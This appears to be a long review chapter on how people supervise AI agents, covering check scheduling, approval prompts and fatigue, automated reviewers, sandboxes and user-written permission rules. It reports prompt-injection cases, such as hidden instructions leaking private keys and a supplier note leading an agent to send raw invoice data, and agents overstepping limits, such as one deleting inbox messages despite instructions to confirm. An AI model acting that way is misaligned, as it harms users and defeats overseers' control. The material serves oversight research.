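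LookOut made one decision at a time, and its main uncertainty was what the user wanted. An agent can identify the user's goal correctly and still carry it out wrong, and an error at step 1 can ruin steps 4 and 5.

### How people check an agent's work

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a model for long tasks. They first watched eight people use three existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel, filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants checked every step of the first task and only the results of the other four.

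Most of them went through the same cycle:

1. **Confirmation:** They compared the result with what they had asked for.
2. **Diagnosis:** If it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. **Correction:** They told the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redoing:** They waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

Participants reached diagnosis in 35 of the 40 runs and correction in 33. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Six said being able to take control during the work did not help much because they still did not know when to look. In five runs, participants failed to identify an error. Three of these were in a cooking game, where participants saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked the first mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself.

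### A model of when to check

Zhou and colleagues' model selects the schedule of checks with the shortest expected time to a correct result. Its inputs are the probability that the agent gets each step right and four durations: c to confirm the work at a check, d to inspect one step during diagnosis, k to explain a correction, and r for the agent to redo a step. These inputs can vary by step, but the formula is easier to read if they are constant.

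Suppose the user last confirmed the work after step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time to finish is:

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × T\*(j) + the sum, for each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × d + k + (j − m + 1) × r + T\*(m − 1)]

T\* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end of the task. The software works backwards from the end to find the best next check after each step. Suppose the user confirmed step 5, checks again after step 10 and finds that the first mistake was in step 8. The user inspects steps 6, 7 and 8 and explains the correction, the agent redoes steps 8, 9 and 10, and the calculation continues from step 7, the last step known to be correct.

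In simulations of a 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step if the agent got 70% or fewer of its steps right. At 99%, it placed only one, at the end. It added checks where unreliable steps were clustered. It spaced checks further apart when each check took longer or redoing work was quicker.

The model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong and that the user can always tell which. It also counts only time, so a wrong payment matters only for the time it takes to redo. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

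### Do the extra checks save time?

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent in shopping, image-editing and cooking tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice with similar content, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The researchers planted errors early, in the middle or late. They gave each person one run without an error so that people would not always expect one.

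With the model's checks, tasks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.5% less time. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error occurred early and 2% when it occurred in the middle, but added 4.5% when it occurred late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, and most said the checks did not disrupt their work.

The saving may matter less than it appears to. The agent's execution made up 78% of the measured time, and a user could do something else while it ran. Participants probably did not sit through all of the time that the researchers counted, because each session lasted about 15 minutes and seven tasks of about four minutes each would take almost twice that. The agent also got only 87.5% to 93% of its steps right, depending on the task, and the checks would catch fewer errors with a more reliable agent.

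The participants did not try any other schedule of intermediate checks, so the experiment cannot show that the model's placement was the best. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than checks at random places when the random schedule had the best average number of checks. The number of checks may therefore matter more than their exact placement.

### Twenty steps, with and without rewind

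An invented example shows how checking and rewinding interact. An agent carries out 20 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of error. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one error. Suppose also that:

- The agent takes 30 seconds per step, so a perfect run takes 10 minutes.
- A check takes the user 20 seconds and always reveals an error if there is one.
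- After a failed check, the user spends 5 seconds on each step since the last successful check until they find the first error.

With rewind, the agent goes back to just before the wrong step and continues from there. Without it, the agent starts the whole job again and the user repeats the checks. Repeated steps can also go wrong. The average times are:

| When the user checks | Total time with rewind | Total time without rewind | User's own time with rewind | User's own time without rewind |
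|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 17.0 min | 20.8 min | 6.8 min | 8.3 min |
| After every fifth step | 12.2 min | 14.8 min | 1.6 min | 1.9 min |
| Only at the end | 12.9 min | 15.9 min | 0.8 min | 0.9 min |

The table leaves out the time to explain corrections, because the expected number of corrections does not depend on when the user checks.

Checking every fifth step gives the shortest total time with or without rewind. Checking after every step takes 4.8 minutes longer with rewind and 6 minutes longer without it. Rewind saves between 2.6 and 3.8 minutes, depending on the schedule, so a poor schedule can add more time than rewind saves.

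A user who does other work while the agent runs may care more about the last two columns, where a single check at the end is best. However, reviewing 20 steps may take longer than reviewing five. If the final check took a minute, the user would spend about 1.7 minutes in total with rewind, roughly the same as with a check after every fifth step.

### One step that cannot be undone

Now suppose that step 15 sends the emails to customers. Rewinding cannot recall them, and a check at the end comes too late to stop them. The agent can ask just before it sends them, and whether this is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

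- p, the chance that the emails are wrong;
- q, the chance that the reviewer catches the error if there is one;
- L, the loss if wrong emails go out;
- a, the cost of asking.

Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With one, an error gets through only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is p × (1 − q) × L + a. Asking is cheaper if p × L is greater than this, which simplifies to:

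p × q × L > a

Suppose the user has just confirmed steps 1 to 14, so p is 2%. Fixing an error with the customers would take 300 minutes, and answering the question takes one minute. Without the question, the expected loss is 6 minutes. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors prevents 4.8 minutes of that loss, so asking saves time. A reviewer who catches 10% prevents only 0.6 minutes, which is less than the minute spent answering. The question breaks even when the reviewer catches about 17% of errors.

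If nobody has checked the earlier steps, an error in any of the 15 could make the emails wrong. The chance of this is 26%, and the expected loss is 78 minutes. Asking even the reviewer who catches 10% of errors is now worthwhile, because it prevents about 8 minutes of loss. But it gives little protection, since about 70 minutes of expected loss remain.

Asking too often can also lower q, the reviewer's catch rate. Suppose the agent also asks about the 19 reversible steps, and approval fatigue reduces q from 80% to 40%. The question about the emails then prevents 2.4 minutes of loss instead of 4.8, and the other questions take 19 minutes to answer. The rule therefore depends as much on the catch rate, for which the next section gives measurements, as on the agent's error rate.

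If reviewers catch few errors, a designer can do more by changing L, p or q than by adding questions. The agent could email five customers first and wait for replies, which reduces the loss from a mistake (L). It could check its list of recipients against the billing records, which reduces the chance of a mistake (p). Showing "400 recipients" in large type in the prompt might raise the chance that the reviewer catches a mistake (q). L should include the customers' trouble as well as the company's, or the agent will ask too rarely.

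### Reviewing the plan

A plan gives the user several decisions to check at once. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how much this helps. They had 248 people use a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

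Involving people helped fix flawed plans and execution errors, but it also took more mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions and sometimes made the plan worse. It did not make people better at telling when to trust the assistant, and He and colleagues suspect that plausible but wrong plans misled participants. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now long out of date. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their flawed plans probably look at least as plausible.

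Microsoft Research combined plan review with later controls in an open-source prototype, which Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe. It works like this:

1. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language.
2. The user edits the steps directly or describes the changes in a message. The agent starts only after the user accepts the plan.
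3. During the work, the user can pause the agent, take over its web browser and hand it back. The agent can also ask for help, but its instructions tell it to do its best by itself first.
4. If the agent needs a new plan, the user has to approve that too.
5. An "action guard" checks each action before it runs.

Developers label each type of action for the guard as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a separate language model decides whether to ask the user. These labels are a coarser version of the reversibility classes.

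### Magentic-UI with simulated and real users

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the system with simulated users, language models that reviewed its plans and answered its questions. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the agent alone got 30.3% right. It got 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% with one that ran on the same model as the agent but had a human-written plan for each question. In that last setup, the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

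This shows that a little outside knowledge can help a lot, but not that people would provide it equally well. In 18% of tasks, the agent had no final answer and the simulated user with the plan supplied it. Despite instructions not to give the answer away, the simulated user also did so in about 6% of the tasks that the agent answered. Unlike a person, it did not get bored or have other work to do.

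In the study with real users, 12 people each supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices. They gave the system a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, though only five said they would like to use it frequently. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, and the agent's safeguards made several of them more comfortable leaving it in the background.

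Half of the participants thought that approving an item for a shopping cart was unnecessary, but participants did want to approve payments and emails. Some were annoyed that they had to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves. Four wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, a feature Chase had admired in Devin.

Participants did not always act on the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website for ticket prices but trusted the agent anyway. The study had no comparison group and did not measure how many errors participants caught, so it shows what they liked and found annoying rather than whether they supervised well.

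Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded with the standard protections on. When they switched these off, hidden instructions got the agent to leak private keys, among other things. The protections included isolating the agent from the user's own files and browser, so the test does not show how much the approval prompts contributed.

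### Cocoa: sharing the steps

In Magentic-UI, the user mostly reviews the agent's work. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor for researchers in which the user and the agent divide the steps of a plan between them. For example, the agent can search for papers, the user can choose the relevant ones, and the agent can then summarise them. The user can run the whole plan or one step at a time. They can also correct the result of a step and rerun the later steps, so the plan can change as the work proceeds.

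Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat. The two did not differ significantly in ease of use or usefulness. With Cocoa, they spent less of the session just inspecting results (34%, compared with 54% with the chat) and more of it editing them.

Their reasons for choosing when to stop resemble the factors in the confirmation model. Some ran the agent one step at a time because a bad list of papers would waste all the later steps. Others let it continue because they could go back and correct a step later, and often would not need to.

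In the laboratory, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, partly because they were curious about what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, especially writing, close reading and decisions about the main idea. Feng and colleagues suggest giving risky steps, such as those involving passwords, to the user even if the agent could do them. Users have to think about a step when they do it themselves, which they may not do if they only approve it.

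The chat window lacked both an editable plan and separate steps, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the agent easier to steer. All the participants worked in or near computer science. The researchers did not test whether participants caught more of the agent's errors.

### When the estimates are wrong

All these rules depend on estimates. In the 20-step example with rewind, checking every fifth step is faster than checking only at the end if the error rate is 2%. If the rate is really 1%, checking only at the end is slightly faster, at 11.6 minutes compared with 11.8. If it is 5%, checking only at the end takes 16.9 minutes, compared with 13.5 for checking every fifth step.

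Zhou and colleagues propose starting with an agent's accuracy on benchmarks and adjusting that figure after each success or failure. They acknowledge that benchmarks can make an agent look more reliable than it is on practical work. Another difficulty is that a failed step may look like a success if nobody checks it, so the evidence for trusting the agent gets weaker as it earns trust and stops less often.

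Users' impressions are not a safe substitute. Participants in the same study thought shopping was simple and needed few checks, but agents often got it wrong. The agent's own confidence, which Devin's rule for approving plans relies on, is not a safe substitute either, because an agent can be confident in a mistake it has not noticed. Mozannar and colleagues had no data on when an interruption was right, so they settled on their instructions for when to interrupt by trying out the system.

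To decide when to stop, an agent needs to estimate whether help would save the run, as well as how likely the run is to fail. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibration Is Not Control* that two runs can be equally likely to fail when only one of them can still be saved. They tested this on simulated household tasks by replaying each run to the same point and trying three options from there: continuing, handing over to an expert program and giving up. At points where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%.

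The researchers then corrected one of the risk scores so that its predictions matched the actual failure rates almost exactly, but decisions based on it did not improve. Decisions improved when they trained the software to predict how much an intervention would help. On 300 new tasks, the agent handed over to a stronger model in 35% of runs instead of 48% and succeeded in 45% instead of 37%. The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning questions.

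These experiments did not use human helpers. To train similar software for human reviewers, researchers would need to compare what happens from the same point in a task with and without a person's help. Checkpoints make that comparison possible, but collecting enough examples would take up a lot of the attention the software is supposed to save.

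## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

In the earlier example of an agent that asks before it emails customers, asking saved time only if the reviewer caught at least about 17% of errors. In a large test Anthropic published in August 2026, people caught a slightly smaller share, even though the commands were clearly dangerous.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 testers whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed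 text changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. With this many people, chance would move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. At that catch rate, the question about the emails would prevent about 0.8 minutes of expected loss but take a minute to answer.

Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

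| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

In this study, adding human review to the automated review would have caught little more than the software alone. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through, so counting their refusals too would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the commands that the software had passed might get fewer prompts and read them more carefully, but the study did not test this.

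Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue and with the warning in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) that asking about everything can be less safe than asking less often.

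However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have reached their fiftieth sooner, and they may have been careless from the start. So some of the drop could reflect who was still answering prompts late in a session rather than fatigue.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts without reviewing each command, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

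The approval rate is hard to interpret. Suppose one command in 100 should be refused. Someone who judged every command perfectly would approve 99%, so a user who approved 97% would be refusing too many. But a user who paid no attention and refused three commands in 100 at random would also approve 97%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This gap could come from what users are deciding as well as how carefully they read. People can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design or remembering a requirement they forgot to mention, but hardly anyone has a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

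The planted command avoids this problem because every tester should have refused it. Most prompts are safe, which may explain why the testers had stopped checking, but their 910 approvals were still wrong.

### What the planted command does not settle

The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a study environment. But people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful. A developer working on a live system has more to lose but also more to think about besides the prompt, so it is hard to say whether real users would do better or worse than 13.6%.

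People probably catch subtler mistakes less often. The billing agent's command at step 4 was a normal database command with one wrong condition, and a person who approves a clearly dangerous command is unlikely to notice an error like that.

The study also includes little data on false alarms. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers refused, or how many the automated reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. These numbers matter because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless.

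An approval does not show why the tester gave it. The tester may not have read the command, may have read it without understanding it, or may have understood it and thought it acceptable in a test environment. Fewer prompts would help with inattention, but a tester who did not understand the command would need a clearer prompt. Somebody who tests software without writing it might not recognise a dangerous shell command, and it is unclear whether these testers write software. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but a chart caption that Willison (2026) quotes in a blog post about the announcement calls them "paid developers".

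Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it sells Claude Code and was using the study to justify making the automated reviewer the default. Even so, modest flaws in the study's design would not close the gap between 13.6% and 89%. Willison wanted independent confirmation of some of Anthropic's other claims, but he accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. He also pointed out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands.

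The study measures how an average tester performs, not what a careful person could do. In its earlier post, Anthropic said that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Do people become less careful with practice?

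Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same decline in code review. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

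Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. The agents received updates during the period, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. The 97% figure has the same problem, and researchers could address both by planting errors.

Reviewing an agent's code carefully does not seem to make people careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of these kinds without close review. Among the others, 67% did, and the difference was not statistically significant.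 Yet reviewing the finished code will not reveal that a command read a password file.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve actions more freely.

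Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive kinds of action without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people both read diffs and look closely at approval prompts.

People can miss harmful behaviour outside approval prompts too. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. The researchers also tested warnings and concluded that a warning should interrupt the user and be easy to verify. Approval prompts always interrupt the user, but often provide no easy way to check what the user is approving.

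### What a prompt leaves out

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, such as deleted or overwritten files. The rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that could lead to harm. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss.

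The user's review, or the lack of one, was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, a prompt had not given the user enough information. Some reports fall into both groups. The reports show how prompts fail but not how often, because people rarely publish a report when a prompt works.

The main problem is that prompts show commands and not their effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script. `cargo build`, the usual command for building Rust programs, can also run scripts from other people's packages. A malicious package's script can read the user's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers. A user could read this prompt carefully and still see no reason to refuse.

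Other commands show the user too much detail. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, it proposed a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for the result. The approval prompt also included an option to skip future approvals for `sed -i`, the part of the script that edits a file in place. Choosing that option would have allowed later `sed -i` edits to any file.

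Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that has users review the effects of commands instead of the commands themselves. The agent can run its commands, but YoloFS holds back all file changes until the user has reviewed them. It prompts the user in advance only when a command tries to reach a file outside the freely accessible area. With `cargo build`, the user would not be asked about the command itself but would see a request to read the SSH key, which is much easier to judge.

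On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. The approach can therefore reduce the number of questions, but a program gave all the answers, so the test doesn't show whether people would answer better. YoloFS also protects only files, so it could not hold back the billing agent's credits or emails.

### How practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that answering every request defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds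 I have to click something".

These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. Still, the answers show where people direct their attention. About 77% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if dangerous requests look dangerous, and a command like `cargo build` can read a secret key without appearing to.

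The participants also cared about whether an action fitted the task, how much it would affect and whether they could undo it. A command alone shows little of this. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse the action. In the billing job, the step 4 prompt could show that the company can deduct the credits later, and the step 5 prompt could show that nobody can recall the emails.

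Refusing a request can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether Codex was respecting the refusals or had found a way around them. If the billing employee refuses the emails, they might object to the wording or might not want the agent to contact customers at all. An agent that assumed the former could put the same apology on the customers' account pages. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

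### An experiment with four kinds of prompt

Sometimes an action is wrong only because of what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the external auditor. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

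To find out what a reviewer needs to see, Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt:

- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action;
- a prompt that also gave the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient;
- a prompt that added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps in time order;
- a prompt with the same facts as the log version, but organised around the consequence of the action.

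In the invoice example, the last version quoted the user's restriction, followed by the statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and links to the steps in the log that supported it. It did not label the action as breaking the rules, so the reviewer still had to compare the consequence with the restriction.

Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which made 960 decisions in total:

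| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the conventional prompt. A summary that organised the same facts around the consequence lowered them by a further 8.3 points. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the summary's effect was a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The summary probably helps, but the data are also compatible with no benefit. It saved reviewers about five seconds per decision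 compared with the log.

The summary did not help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary. Hossain and colleagues think a one-sentence summary may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

Even with the conventional prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe actions, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yet two-thirds of their unsafe requests looked harmless without the earlier steps, as in the invoice example, while Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous. The volunteers had only to review requests, made just 12 decisions, and saw unsafe requests half the time. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that Anthropic's testers missed so many dangerous commands largely because they were not paying attention, and less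 because the commands were hard to judge.

### What a better prompt costs

Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work than in this experiment, so reviewers would refuse more safe actions and spend more time for each unsafe one they stop. If 10 in 1,000 requests were unsafe and reviewers behaved as they did in the study, conventional prompts would lead them to let 5 or 6 unsafe actions through, refuse about 80 safe ones and spend roughly 4.5 hours deciding. With consequence summaries, they would let 2 or 3 through, refuse about 140 safe ones and spend roughly 9 hours. They would therefore stop three more unsafe actions with the summaries, but refuse about 60 more safe ones and spend almost five more hours deciding.

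The real numbers would differ, because people who seldom see an unsafe request would probably approve more of everything. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger in that situation. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Still, the calculation suggests keeping detailed prompts for a few actions with serious consequences. Nine hours is far too long to spend approving a thousand file edits that the user could undo, but half a minute is a short time to spend checking an email to 400 customers.

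A summary would probably help less in the billing example than in the invoice example. The invoice user had stated a restriction, so the prompt could show it next to the consequence, but the billing employee never told the agent that only 60 customers had paid twice. A summary could show that the emails will go to everyone who changed plans in March, but this would alert only an employee who remembered the date of the update.

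The summary also has to be correct, as it always was in the experiment. In practice, software has to produce it by tracking which files and data each result came from. When Hossain and colleagues tested their tracking software on 120 violations, it detected 107, missed 7 and marked the other 6 as having insufficient evidence. If the software missed a violation, the reviewer would see a reassuring summary, and nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice the error.

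The researchers also let the software block actions without asking anyone. With this change, one of their agents carried out an unsafe action in 6 of 120 runs with an attack, down from 52. Completed tasks fell from 104 to 100 in 120 runs without an attack. They suggest letting the software decide clear cases and asking a person only when evidence is missing, with the missing evidence named in the prompt.

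## Can standing rules or an automated reviewer replace approval prompts?

Many users already switch approval prompts off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI Codex users who got tired of approving ordinary commands gave the agent full access, wrote very broad rules or approved commands they did not understand.

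There are more careful ways to ask less often:

| Alternative | How it works | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | The software allows, blocks or asks about a kind of action, as the user decided in advance | Foreseeing which actions will come up, and answering whenever the rule is "ask" |
| Permission for a session | One answer covers similar actions until the session ends | Checking the results |
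| Sandbox | The computer limits which files and networks the agent can reach | Setting the limits, and deciding when the agent may go beyond them |
| Automated reviewer | A second model allows or blocks actions | Helping when the agent gets stuck, and noticing what the reviewer missed |

### Rules, sessions and sandboxes

A standing rule is more dependable than an instruction in the conversation because the harness enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

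But a rule can cover more than the user intends. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Devin's settings for individual tools have the same weakness.

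Permission for a whole session is quicker to give but just as easy to make too broad. If the billing employee allows database commands for the rest of the session after seeing a harmless customer lookup, the command that credits 400 accounts also runs without a prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that such permissions accumulate and that products offer no systematic way to narrow them.

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do without judging individual actions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs on the user's computer in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. By default, the agent has no network access and can usually change only the current project. In such a sandbox, the billing agent could repair the code but could not reach the live database or email anyone. To finish the job, it would need somebody to give it access to the database and email, and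 the sandbox would then allow it to issue either 60 credits or 400.

Anthropic notes that sandboxes also take work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. For example, OpenAI published a configuration that lists websites Codex may contact, such as Microsoft's login page, and others it may not, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin.

### An experiment with people's own rules

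Yan tested whether people without software backgrounds were better protected by rules they had written themselves. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States supervised a simulated assistant for one day, which included a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

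One group approved or denied every action. Another had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions through and left ten to the participant, including every action that overreached. Before the day began, a third group set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The options were "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never". Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

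| | Approved each action | Had an automated reviewer | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked about it | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which means they let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with the automated reviewer, but the difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

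The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time, because people had to write them first. They would probably save time over a longer period, since users write each rule only once. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so that feeling was a poor indicator of how much overreach they stopped.

### Stating a preference without committing to a rule

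Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules turned 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions into prompts, and participants approved 133 of those prompts. Another 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. So most of the overreach that went through did so because participants approved it, and very little because their rules were too permissive.

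Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. Someone who chooses "ask" prefers to decide case by case but does not commit to any decision. If the billing employee sets credits to "ask", they will see the same prompt at step 4 as they would without a rule, and may approve it for the same reasons.

Participants had good reason to choose "ask". A rule about spending covered both the ride they needed and the lounge pass they had not asked for, so "never" would have blocked the ride and "allow" would have let the agent buy the pass. Before writing their rules, participants had judged two examples in each category. Their two answers differed in 66 cases, and in 53 of those they later chose "ask".

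This does not explain all the "ask" rules. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without hindering the task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not have known what the assistant would try. Some also changed their minds when they saw a particular request. Participants approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that matched something they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

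It is unclear why people who had written rules approved more of the overreach they were shown. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, and they might have refused more often than the rest. But this cannot explain the whole result, because the rule writers blocked less overreach even counting automatic blocks. Perhaps people who had set up a protection felt they could relax a little, though the experiment did not test this.

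Participants may also have wanted some of the actions they approved. In every group, more than 80% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the task, so participants who bought travel insurance because they wanted it count as having failed to block it.

Assignment to the three groups was not fully random, because Yan first assigned people at random but then recruited more only for the group that wrote rules, which had ended up small. In the original random sample, with just 16 rule writers, the gap was 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not create it. Yan had registered the outcomes in advance, but the analysis of which rules people chose was exploratory. The scripted day took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data, so people might set stricter rules for their own bank accounts.

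The four categories were also very broad, and narrower rules might work better. Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated decisions and propose rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. It could also show which actions would trigger prompts again under an "ask" rule. In the billing job, a useful rule would block any command that credits more than 100 customers. An employee who expected about 60 credits could write this rule without knowing anything about databases.

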